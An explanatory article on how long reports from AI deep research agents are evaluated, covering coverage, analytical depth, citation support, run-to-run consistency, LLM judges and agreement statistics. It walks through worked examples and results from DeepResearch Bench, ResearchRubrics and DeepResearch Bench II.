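# Evaluating long AI-written research reports: coverage, analytical depth and consistency between runs

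## What a deep research report is and what can be measured in it

A deep research agent is an AI system that plans an investigation, searches the web and reads pages over many steps, and then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists market analyses, policy briefs and itineraries among the common uses.

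Readers of such a report need to know whether it leaves out anything important, whether its reasoning holds up, and whether the same request would produce the same advice if sent again. Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method) to try to measure these qualities.

### From a question to a report

The council of a city of 300,000 people might ask whether to replace its diesel buses with battery-electric ones over the next ten years.

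The agent starts by using a large language model, a system that generates text, to split the question into smaller ones, such as what each kind of bus costs and how far an electric bus can go in winter. Shi and colleagues distinguish parallel planning, which produces all the sub-questions at once, from sequential planning, which bases each sub-question on earlier findings. Parallel planning is faster, but it works poorly when one answer depends on another. For example, the council cannot know how many chargers it needs until it knows the winter range.

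The agent then searches and reads. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this stage to three tools: a search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; a fetch, which returns the text of one page; and a stop command, which ends the collecting. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops, and the pages it has gathered become the evidence available for the report. Some failures at this stage can't be seen in the finished report, such as when a site blocks automated visitors or the agent relies on a snippet without opening the page.

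The agent also has to take notes, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. It condenses what it has read, corrects earlier notes when new information contradicts them, and drops material that looks outdated or irrelevant. If it drops the winter range figure, the report will probably not include it, however good the search was.

Finally, the model writes the report, for which it has to reconcile conflicting sources, order the findings and attach citations. Yu and colleagues warn that when evidence is missing, the model may fill the gap with something it learned in training that no retrieved page supports. In a long investigation, the text can also drift from the original question.

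*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) models these stages as a loop rather than a fixed sequence. The loop updates a "research state", which holds the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate work. At each step the agent uses this state to pick one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize), and the result updates the state for the next step. Agents from different makers increasingly share this basic design, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). The design matters for consistency between runs because each step builds on the state before it, so a different page in the third search can change all the later steps.

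### Why a short correct answer does not settle the matter

The easiest way to test a research agent is to ask it something with a known answer. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) does this with 89 web research tasks whose answers skilled people had worked out beforehand. (The similarly named DeepResearch Bench is a different benchmark, which scores whole reports.) Such tests take little work to mark, their results are hard to dispute, and they show whether an agent can find information.

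They show much less about a report. The bus question has a yes-or-no answer, so a random guess would be right half the time. Even on harder questions, a correct answer need not come from valid reasoning, as Yu and colleagues point out. *TRACE* (2026) likewise criticizes scores that count only final answers, because they cannot distinguish an agent that solved the problem from one that got the answer by luck.

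An examiner also can't write out the perfect report and compare others against it. Two reports on the buses might use different sources and stress different considerations, yet both serve the council well. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes one such agent, notes that nobody can fully specify what evidence a report will need before the investigation begins. An examiner writing an answer key has much the same problem. Quality also has several aspects, and a report can cite its sources faultlessly while ignoring the evidence against its conclusion. For this reason, *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) argues that long reports can rarely be judged by a single reliable check.

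### Six properties of a report

Suppose an examiner decides that a good answer to the bus question covers six main directions: purchase price, running costs, air quality, noise, winter range, and alternatives such as hydrogen. Suppose each direction contains five facts worth reporting, thirty in all. Here are a few lines from two imagined reports.

> Report A: Electric buses cost more to buy than diesel buses. They cost less to run. They produce no exhaust fumes. They are quieter in traffic. They lose range in cold weather.

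> Report B: Cabin heating draws on the same battery as the motor, so a bus that covers 250 km in mild weather covers about 160 km at −10 °C. Eleven of the city's forty routes need more than 160 km a day, so their buses will have to recharge during the day. A charger at the terminus is enough wherever the timetable leaves a ten-minute stop.

*Coverage* is the share of the content a report should contain that is actually in it. Both reports supply five of the thirty facts, so both have a coverage of about 17%. Two further measures show how the reports differ. *Breadth* is how many of the question's main directions a report covers. Report A covers five of the six, and Report B covers one. *Chain depth* is how far a report follows linked facts within one direction. Report A never gets past the first fact, while Report B goes from the heater to the battery, the routes and the timetable. Huang,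 Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRBench Pro* for measuring breadth and depth separately, because a count of facts can give similar scores to reports that cover quite different ground.

*Analytical depth* is the quality of a report's reasoning: comparison, explanation, stated assumptions and justified conclusions. It differs from chain depth, because a report can link several facts without analysing them. For example, a report could tell the council that a certain firm built the depot's chargers, that the firm belongs to a Dutch group, and that the group has a new chairman. Definitions of analytical depth vary somewhat between benchmarks. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a test of investment research, assesses whether a report explains causes, deals with uncertainty and counterarguments, and draws conclusions an investor could act on; it scores the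 quality of the report's assumptions separately. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts stated assumptions as part of reasoning and treats the integration of findings as a separate matter, synthesis. *RubricAtlas* (2026) distinguishes between whether a report carries out the expected analyses and whether its arguments are valid; a report could include every analysis the council wanted and still make logical errors in each.

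*Factual support* is the extent to which evidence backs what a report states. Evaluators usually break the text into *atomic claims*, or minimal factual statements. "The city's 120 buses run on diesel and are nine years old on average" contains three: the number of buses, their fuel and their average age. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common measures. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. If a report makes ten claims and its citations support eight, its citation recall is 80%. Neither measure accounts for what a report omits, so a report containing only one trivial, well-cited claim would score perfectly on both.

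*Consistency* is measured across several reports. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one question, from the first search to the final report. For example, the council might run its agent twice.

> Run 1: The city should replace the whole fleet. Fuel savings repay the higher price in nine years, and a bus lasts twelve.

> Run 2: The city should wait. Savings on fuel repay the higher price only after fourteen years, and a bus lasts twelve.

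Perhaps the first run found a diesel price from an expensive year and the second found one from a cheap year. Each report may cite its source correctly, so both could pass a check of factual support, but the council would still get opposite advice from the two runs. Runs can also be consistent in the topics they discuss but not in the pages they cite. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) draws this distinction in a study of one agent that received the same prompt ten times. Consistent reports can still be wrong, since an agent could make the same mistake in the payback period every time.

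### Who does the marking

Experts are the natural choice to grade these reports, but they are slow. Haque and colleagues found in preliminary work that grading one financial report took an annotator tens of hours. Hwang and colleagues gave experts a much smaller task, which was to read three reports on a scientific question and rank them by overall preference. This took 45 to 50 minutes at an average of $31 an hour, so each set of three cost roughly $25. A benchmark with 100 questions and ten agents produces 1,000 reports. At ten hours each, grading them would take one person about five years of full-time work, and the reports from every new version of an agent would need grading too. Running each agent several times on the same question would multiply the grading time further.

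Most benchmarks therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model that marks or compares reports in place of a human. The judge receives the question, the report and a set of instructions, and returns marks, often with a short justification. This is cheap enough to do thousands of times, but Shi and colleagues report that LLM judges may favour longer answers, particular writing styles, or systems that resemble themselves. A judge can also give the same report different marks on different occasions. If an unchanged report gets 64 points today and 61 tomorrow, the difference is *judge noise*. If the same agent runs again and produces a new report that gets 55, some of the drop may be judge noise and some may be *run-to-run variance*, the difference between reports, or their scores, when the same agent repeats the same question. Separating the two requires scoring each report more than once.

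To make the marking less arbitrary, many benchmarks give the judge a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria, often weighted. A small rubric for the bus question might be: gives the purchase price of both kinds of bus (3 points); explains why cold weather reduces range (2 points); mentions the effect on air quality (1 point). Report A gives no prices and no explanation, so it gets 1 point out of 6, and Report B gets 2. If the first criterion had required only a statement of whether electric buses cost more, Report A would have got 4. Scores therefore depend heavily on who writes the criteria and how. Hwang and colleagues note that some rubrics also reward clarity and organisation. Scores from those rubrics don't measure coverage alone.

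Marking against a rubric is usually *pointwise* judging, which scores one report alone. *Pairwise* judging compares two reports on the same question to decide which is better. People tend to find this easier because they need not first agree on a general definition of "good", and it can reveal small differences that a fixed scale misses. Wu and colleagues give the example of two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One models total demand under several scenarios, and the other separates older people who need care at home from active retirees who want to travel. Both may satisfy a checklist, but a judge comparing them must decide which analysis helps the reader more. However, the better of two reports may still be bad. Pairwise judging is also laborious, since nine reports on one question make 36 pairs. The order of presentation can also sway a judge, so Wu and colleagues have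 each pair judged twice, with the order swapped.

### Measuring agreement between judges

An LLM judge is worth using only if its marks resemble those of competent people. To check this, researchers have people mark a sample of the same reports and calculate how well the two sets of marks agree.

The simplest statistic is *percentage agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters give the same mark. Suppose a human marks eight of ten criteria as met and two as not met. Judge P marks all ten as met. Judge Q marks one of the human's eight as not met and one of the human's two as met. Both judges agree with the human on eight of the ten criteria, although Judge P would have given the same marks without reading the report.

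*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected from how often each marker uses each mark, then kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For Judge Q, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for "met" plus 0.2 × 0.2 for "not met", or 0.68, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, about 0.38. For Judge P, chance agreement is 0.80, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. No single value is good enough in every setting, because kappa also depends on how common each mark is.

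*Macro-F1* measures how well a judge assigns each mark. For "not met", precision is the share of the judge's "not met" marks that match the human's, and recall is the share of the human's "not met" marks that the judge also gives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values for all the marks, so a rare mark counts as much as a common one. Judge Q has an F1 of 0.88 for "met" and 0.50 for "not met". Judge P has 0.89 and 0, because it never marks "not met" when the human does.

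| Statistic | Judge P (marks everything as met) | Judge Q (one mistake in each group) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Benchmarks are often used to rank agents, and then the order matters more than the individual scores. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs of agents that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties. *Spearman's rho* is based on the square of how many places each agent moves between the rankings, so one agent far out of place lowers rho a lot. Both run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose people rank four agents in the order W, X, Y, Z. A judge that swaps only Y and Z gets five of the six pairs right, for a tau of 0.67 and a rho of 0.80. A judge that moves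 W from first place to last and leaves the others in order gets a tau of 0 and a rho of −0.20.

A judge can have a high rank correlation with people across agents and still be unreliable on individual questions. Hwang and colleagues separate system-level agreement, which compares averages over many questions, from instance-level agreement, which compares individual marks. Suppose people prefer W's report to X's on 60 questions out of 100, and the judge also prefers W's on 60, but not the same 60. Both rank W above X, but they could disagree on as many as 80 of the 100 pairs of reports.

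## DeepResearch Bench: scoring a report against a reference report

Without an answer key, evaluators can compare each report with another report on the same question. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. It has 100 research tasks and two scoring methods: RACE, which scores the quality of a report, and FACT, which checks its citations.

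The team based its choice of topics on 96,147 anonymised queries that people had sent to a chatbot with web search. A language model selected the 44,019 that required several rounds of searching and a full report, then sorted them into 22 topics, such as finance, software and travel. The 100 tasks follow the same mix of topics. Specialists with PhDs or long professional experience wrote them, half in Chinese and half in English.

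### How RACE marks a report

In RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), an LLM judge does most of the evaluation. Beforehand, a model removes the citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can interfere with the judge's scoring.

The judge scores four dimensions. *Comprehensiveness* is whether the report covers the key areas without leaving out anything important. *Insight*, also called depth, is how well it analyses causes, impacts and trends. *Instruction-following* is whether it answers the user's question, and *readability* concerns structure and language. Comprehensiveness roughly corresponds to coverage, and insight is close to analytical depth. However, the judge rates comprehensiveness on a scale by overall impression and does not count facts. The judge's instructions also define comprehensiveness as both breadth and depth of information, so readers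 cannot tell from the score which of the two a report lacks.

The weight of each dimension depends on the task. The judge reads the task and proposes four weights that add up to 1. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. In an example from the judge's instructions, a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars gets 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability.

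The judge then writes criteria for each dimension, again with weights. For a question about remote work and commercial property in American cities, the sample criteria for comprehensiveness include the effects on offices, shops and industrial space (0.20) and the differences between cities (0.15).

Next, the judge receives the new report together with a reference report on the same task. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison and scores both reports from 0 to 10. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time tended to give everything high scores, which hid real differences. The team selected the references from reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research agent produced in April 2025.

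Finally, RACE combines the marks. The weighted average of the criteria gives a mark for each dimension, and the weighted average of the dimensions gives one overall mark per report. If *T* is the overall mark of the new report (the target) and *R* is that of the reference, then

score = 100 × *T* / (*T* + *R*)

RACE calculates this for each task and averages the results over all 100.

Suppose an agent has written a report on the council's bus question, and the judge uses the weights from the charging example. For comprehensiveness, the judge might write three criteria: costs (weight 0.5), winter range (0.3) and alternatives such as hydrogen (0.2). If the new report gets 9, 8 and 5.5 on these, its mark for comprehensiveness is 4.5 + 2.4 + 1.1 = 8.0. The other dimensions work the same way.

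| Dimension | Weight | New report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Overall mark | | 8.4 | 7.9 |

The score is 100 × 8.4 / (8.4 + 7.9), or 51.5.

### What the scores mean

A score of 50 means that the judge gave both reports the same overall mark, whether both were poor and got 4 or both were excellent and got 9. Faults that both reports share therefore largely cancel out. If neither report mentions winter range, the judge may mark both down on that criterion, and the score will hardly change.

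The formula also compresses scores into a narrow range. If the reference report earns 7.9 out of 10, a mediocre report with 6.0 scores 43.2 and a perfect one scores 55.9. When the two reports are about equal, one mark out of ten changes the score by only about three points. In the first results, Gemini's agent scored 48.88, OpenAI's 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and Grok's 40.24.

Dividing a score by its distance from 100 gives the approximate ratio of a report's marks to the reference's. Grok's reports, which scored 40.24, earned about 67% of the reference's marks (40.24 / 59.76), while Gemini's earned about 96%. Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences, and they compare scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100. By their own formula, though, a 45 corresponds to only 82% of the reference's marks, so the real gaps are about twice as wide as that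 comparison suggests.

### How FACT checks citations

RACE scores a report without its citations and without opening any web pages, so a well-argued report with invented figures could score well. FACT (Framework for Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) partly addresses this problem.

A language model first extracts every statement that cites a web address. If several statements cite the same address for the same fact, it keeps only one. A separate tool fetches the text of each page, and the model checks whether that text supports the statement.

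FACT reports two figures. *Citation accuracy* is the share of statement-page pairs that pass, calculated per task and then averaged. A report with no pairs counts as zero. *Effective citations* is the average number of passing pairs per task. For example, if 30 of 40 pairs pass in an agent's report on one task and 9 of 10 pass in its report on another, its citation accuracy is the average of 75% and 90%, or 82.5%, and it has 19.5 effective citations per task.

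An agent can do better on one of the two figures and worse on the other. Gemini's agent had 111 effective citations per task at 81% accuracy, whereas Perplexity's had 31 at 90%. To check the model's decisions, Du and colleagues compared them with human judgments on 100 pairs. The decisions matched for 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

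Citation accuracy is a form of citation precision, so it excludes statements without a citation. A supported statement can also be false, since the cited page may be wrong. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* makes this point and adds that effective citations should be given alongside report length, because longer reports contain more of them.

FACT also tests each citation separately, which is a problem for claims that combine sources. A sentence about payback time might take the price of a bus from one page and the price of diesel from another, and neither page alone would support it. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for their own agent, DualGraph, whose citation accuracy was only 56% to 58%. When they let the model see all the citations for a claim together, on 20 randomly chosen cases, accuracy was 90.5%. The sample is small, but a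 gap of more than 30 points suggests that FACT penalises reports for combining sources, which is a large part of their purpose.

FACT scores also depend on the model that does the checking. When Shi, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rescore the published reports from Gemini's agent, effective citations fell from 111 to 53, though some of the cited pages may have changed or gone offline in the meantime.

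### Does RACE agree with people?

Du and colleagues compared RACE with human experts on the 50 Chinese tasks, using reports from four agents. They recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise, and gave each at most three tasks. Three people scored all four reports on each task. Each person spent about an hour and a half per task, and the scoring took 225 hours in total.

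The four reports for each task form six pairs, so the 50 tasks yield 300 pairs. RACE and the experts' average mark ranked the same report higher in 71.33% of them. The experts agreed with each other 68.44% of the time, and choosing at random would give about 50% agreement.

RACE thus matched the experts roughly as well as they matched each other. Its three-point lead does not show that the judge is better than an expert, because the average of three experts' marks is a steadier target than one expert's marks. The lead is also only slightly larger than the standard error for 300 pairs, which is about 2.6 points and probably more here because pairs from the same task share reports.

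Disagreement among the experts is a bigger limitation. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' scores for the same report differed more than the scores of the four reports differed from each other. Du and colleagues excluded those tasks from part of their analysis. On the remaining 37, Spearman's rho between RACE's scores and the experts' averaged 0.59.

Du and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 0.995 between RACE's average score for each agent and the experts' average. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The result is based on only four agents. Simply asking for a score, without RACE's criteria or weights, gave a correlation of 0.989, even though those scores matched the experts on just 58.89% of pairs.

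The team then removed or changed parts of RACE to find out which ones helped.

| Version of RACE | Agreement with experts on pairs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 71.33% |
| Without weights | 71.11% |
| With the two reports in reverse order | 69.56% |
| With the same fixed criteria for every task | 68.33% |
| Without a reference report | 66.56% |

The reference appears to help most. The weights make a difference of only 0.22 points, which is less than one pair in 300. Reversing the order has a small effect, which RACE does not average out because it uses one fixed order.

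Shi, Ma and colleagues later audited GPT-4.1's RACE scores on individual criteria. They used five reports by OpenAI's agent and five by DualGraph, which GPT-4.1 had scored on 254 criteria in total. Five people with research experience read each report and its reference without knowing who had produced them, then marked GPT-4.1's score and reasoning for each criterion as reasonable or unreasonable. All five judged GPT-4.1's assessment reasonable on 225 of the 254 criteria (88.6%), and 97.5% of the reviewers' individual verdicts were "reasonable".

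These figures are much higher than 71%, but they come from an easier test. A person shown a score of 7 with a plausible justification may well accept it, and might have accepted a 6 or an 8 just as readily. Differences this small can decide which report wins. If one judge gives two reports 7.8 and 7.4, and another gives them 7.4 and 7.8, the auditors could find all four marks reasonable even though the judges disagree about which report is better. Du and colleagues used a stronger test, blind marking, in which people give their own marks before seeing the judge's. The audit does suggest that the judge rarely gives plainly absurd marks, but it covers only ten reports, and GPT-4.1 has never been the benchmark's official judge.

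### Objections to the reference and the criteria

The judge draws up its criteria from the task, not from the reference, so using a machine-written reference is less circular than it might seem. A report can earn credit for important facts that the reference lacks and score above 50. The reference mainly helps the judge spread out its marks.

The reference report's quality affects every score. A report marked 8.4 overall scores 51.5 against a reference marked 7.9, but it would score 56.4 against one marked 6.5 and 48.3 against one marked 9.0. The reference's mark can also vary between comparisons, because the judge marks it again alongside each new report. The references date from April 2025, so newer agents can score higher just by including later developments.

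Another difficulty is that the judge writes the criteria without doing any research, so they may leave out something a specialist would consider essential. For instance, a general-purpose model might leave out the capacity of the local electricity grid, which a transport engineer might insist on including. The judge must then rely on its own knowledge to decide whether a report has covered a criterion properly. Agreement fell when Du and colleagues used fixed criteria, which suggests that criteria tailored to the task are better than generic ones, but they did not compare the tailored criteria with criteria written by experts.

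Other researchers have tried to make the standard more explicit. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) refines the benchmark's prompts and adds structured checklists. ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II use criteria that people wrote or revised.

### New judges and current scores

The first official judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reference reports and one of the agents under test also came from Google. In April 2026, the benchmark's makers announced in their repository, Ayanami0730's *DeepResearch Bench*, that Google would retire the model in June. They therefore tested three replacements on the human marks from their original study. Ayanami0730 reported in May that GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.00% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.33% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.00%. Agreement between the experts was now 68.78%. GPT-5.5 became the official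 judge for RACE, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini took over FACT.

However, the new judge's scores correlated less closely with the experts' average marks for the four agents (0.897) than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in the original study (0.995).

Several judges have now scored the same published reports, so comparing their scores shows how much the choice of judge matters. The scores in the middle column come from Shi, Ma and colleagues, and those in the last column come from the official leaderboard of 14 September 2026, which the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces.

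| Agent or model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.88 | 52.54 | 49.98 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 46.68 | 47.84 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 42.44 | 43.05 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.24 | 41.01 | 41.22 |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 33.46 | 43.08 | not listed |

The four deep research agents rank in the same order under all three judges. Gemini's lead over OpenAI ranges from 1.9 to 5.9 points, but it does not shrink when an OpenAI model is the judge. Favouritism by the Gemini judge is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

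The last row is more troubling because it suggests that a judge may favour text like its own. GPT-4.1 with a search tool scored 33.46 under Gemini 2.5 Pro, far below Grok's agent. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it gained almost ten points and overtook both Grok's and Perplexity's agents. GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to other low-scoring systems, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search, which rose from 28.48 to 34.32. But its own reports gained the most, which is consistent with such a bias, though one case is not enough to establish it.

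Smaller shifts occur even without an announced change of judge. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) quotes a January 2026 leaderboard score of 46.45 for OpenAI's agent, about half a point below the original paper's figure.

For this reason, DeepResearch Bench keeps scores from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards. In April 2026, Xiaoyi DeepResearch led under Gemini 2.5 Pro with 57.00. In the September snapshot under GPT-5.5, the leaders were ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch with 55.99, cellcog-max with 55.78 and SPIA DeepResearch with 55.12. The references were still the April 2025 Gemini reports, so a score of 55.99 means that the leader's reports earned about 27% more marks than those references. Readers need to know which judge was used before they can compare either leaderboard with a figure such as the 58.03 that Yan, Xu and colleagues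 (2026) report for their agent DuMate-DeepResearch.

The LongCat team also ran newer commercial agents through RACE with the official judge. ChatGPT's agent scored 54.95, Claude's 53.43 and Gemini's 50.21, while LongCat's scored 55.25. The team cautions that its 0.30-point lead does not establish a statistically significant difference. The same caution applies to the top of the official leaderboard, where first place leads second by 0.21 points. The human study is of little use for judging gaps this small, because the scores of its four agents spanned more than eight points.

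## ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II: marking against expert checklists

In RACE, the judge writes the criteria itself, without researching the question. In two later benchmarks, people decide the criteria and the judge only checks whether a report meets them. People write every criterion in ResearchRubrics, while in DeepResearch Bench II a model extracts criteria from expert articles and people correct them.

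### How people turn a request into criteria

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 101 research requests with 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 for each request. Topics range from AI research to consumer advice and creative writing. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 per request. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

Three people work on each request. The first drafts the request and its criteria, the second comments on the draft until the two agree, and the third makes the final changes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a request about whether social media has done more good than harm. In the first draft, one criterion asks whether the report talks about "different stuff like politics" and is worth 1 point. The final version requires the report to identify at least five areas of society, gives examples such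 as mental health and the economy, and is worth 5 points. Markers may disagree about what "different stuff" means, but they can count the areas a report identifies.

The weights run from −5 to 5. A criterion worth 4 or 5 is mandatory, and a report that fails it is fundamentally flawed. Criteria worth 1 to 3 are desirable but optional. Negative weights penalise faults such as factual errors and padding.

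The criteria fall into six categories. Explicit requirements (28% of all criteria) are things the user asked for, and implicit requirements (39%) are things a well-informed reader would expect anyway. If the council asked what electric buses cost, the purchase price would be an explicit requirement and the cost of chargers an implicit one. Another 16% concern synthesis, meaning whether a report connects information from several sources or merely lists it. The rest concern citations, clarity and instructions such as those on format.

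The people who write the criteria have a strong background in science or technology and know how to design tests. They choose topics they know but need not be specialists, so they could miss some of the same things as RACE's judge.

### From criteria to a score

The judge gives each criterion a verdict: satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). If *w* is the weight of a criterion and *m* is the verdict, then

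score = 100 × (sum of *w* × *m* over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

For a criterion with a negative weight, "satisfied" means that the report has the fault. Sharma and colleagues work through three criteria from the social media request:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points with partial credit | Points without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies at least five areas of society | +5 | Satisfied | 5 | 5 |
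| Discusses a law or policy response in at least one area | +3 | Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| Makes blanket claims, especially about mental health, without citations | −4 | Partially satisfied | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |

The positive weights add up to 8, so the report scores 3/8, or 37.5%. The team also tested yes-or-no marking, which treats a partially satisfied criterion as not satisfied. The report then loses no points for its uncited claims and scores 5/8, or 62.5%.

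The example is unusual because its only partial verdict is on a fault. Most criteria are positive, so agents generally score lower without partial credit. Penalties can also push a score below zero. A report that met neither positive criterion and had the fault in full would score −50%.

### What the agents missed

With partial credit, Gemini's agent scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. With yes-or-no marking, they scored 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%.

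Implicit requirements accounted for the largest share of failures, making up 45% to 49% of the criteria that an agent failed in an average task. Part of the reason is that 39% of all criteria are implicit. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of these failures involved optional criteria, which suggests that agents meet the basic unstated expectations and miss the finer ones.

Weak synthesis, the other main problem, accounted for 25% to 29% of failures in tasks that tested it. Explicit requirements accounted for a similar share, but there are nearly twice as many of them. So an agent may find the right studies and still fail to work out what they show together.

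Scores were also lower on requests that need a longer chain of reasoning. Gemini's agent scored 71.9% on one-step requests and 66.1% on those that take four or more steps. Sharma and colleagues describe the drops as sharp, but scores fell by only three to six points, and the one-step group has just 19 requests.

Length may explain some of the differences between agents. Gemini's reports averaged about 7,500 words, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800. A longer report has more chances to meet a criterion, so Perplexity's low score may partly reflect its shorter reports, which some readers would prefer. Within each agent's reports, however, length correlated only weakly with score, at no more than 0.28.

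Newer agents score higher. In September 2026, the LongCat team reported 74.21 for ChatGPT's agent and 79.83 for its own. Those scores come from yes-or-no marking, so they are comparable with the original best of 61.5%, not 67.7%. Implicit requirements are still harder than explicit ones. ChatGPT's agent scored 70.36 on implicit requirements and 83.57 on explicit ones.

### Does the judge agree with people?

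Nine experts marked the agents' 303 reports, and Sharma and colleagues compared the experts' verdicts with those of three LLM judges. Macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes-or-no marking but fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 with partial credit. The team concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the agents any better.

Some of that fall occurs because adding a third possible mark lowers the score expected by chance. If all marks were equally common, random marking would get a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two possible marks and 0.33 with three. The judges still do worse with partial credit after allowing for this, but the difference is smaller than in the raw figures.

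Even with a macro-F1 of 0.76, the judge gets a fair number of criteria wrong. Many of these errors should cancel out over 101 requests, but they may not within a single report.

The wording of the criteria also affects macro-F1. Including a few examples in each criterion raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 with yes-or-no marking. When a language model expanded each criterion to about 100 words with extra details and examples, macro-F1 fell by about 0.20, to between 0.51 and 0.56, probably because the model had added requirements that the human markers never applied.

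### Taking the answers from expert articles

Many criteria in ResearchRubrics name a topic without giving the answer. A judge can determine whether a report discusses a social media law, but may be unable to determine whether the report describes it correctly.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *DeepResearch Bench II* by putting the answer into the criterion. For a question about small cities that are losing workers, they would reject the criterion "gave reasons for labor loss" and instead require the report to state that the cause is a mismatch in the structure of jobs. The judge only has to compare two statements, so it needs no knowledge of labour markets.

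The answers come from 132 articles, one for each task. The team, which includes the original DeepResearch Bench team, started from that benchmark's questions and looked for openly licensed expert articles on the same or similar questions. It kept articles that required extensive research and real analysis, and whose findings did not depend on laboratory experiments. Half of the tasks are in English and half in Chinese.

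A language model first writes a task and a set of criteria from each article. The judge then marks the article against those criteria. If the article passes fewer than 90% of either the recall or the analysis criteria, the model has probably invented something, so it starts again. Annotators then remove redundant or illogical criteria and clarify the wording. Finally, specialists check that each criterion is correct and essential to the task. They spent more than 400 hours on this, or about three hours per task.

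The result is 9,430 yes-or-no criteria. An average task has about 53 for *information recall*, 13 for *analysis* and 6 for *presentation*. Information recall corresponds closely to coverage, and analysis to analytical depth. The criteria are unweighted, so a task's score is the share of criteria that the report meets, and nearly three quarters of the score depends on recall.

Li and colleagues tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by comparing its verdicts with those of human markers on ten reports. The judge agreed with the human markers on 91.75% of the criteria, with an F1 of 0.90. The sample is small, and the F1 may not be calculated in the same way as the macro-F1 in ResearchRubrics, but the high agreement fits the idea that specific criteria are easier to mark.

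### Higher scores for analysis than for recall

None of the eight agents in the original study met half of the criteria. The table shows four of those agents, followed by the four that the LongCat team tested in September 2026.

| Agent | Judge | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.98 | 49.85 | 89.16 | 45.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.09 | 48.94 | 91.85 | 44.60 |
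| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.91 | 51.91 | 90.24 | 41.98 |
| Perplexity | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.05 | 44.47 | 79.34 | 38.58 |
| LongCat | GPT-5.5 | 46.42 | 60.69 | 83.13 | 51.35 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | GPT-5.5 | 44.37 | 51.15 | 81.02 | 48.18 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | GPT-5.5 | 41.97 | 52.26 | 86.98 | 47.16 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | GPT-5.5 | 41.75 | 51.28 | 84.81 | 46.72 |

All eight original agents scored 9 to 17 points higher on analysis than on recall. The newer agents also scored higher on analysis, by 7 to 14 points.

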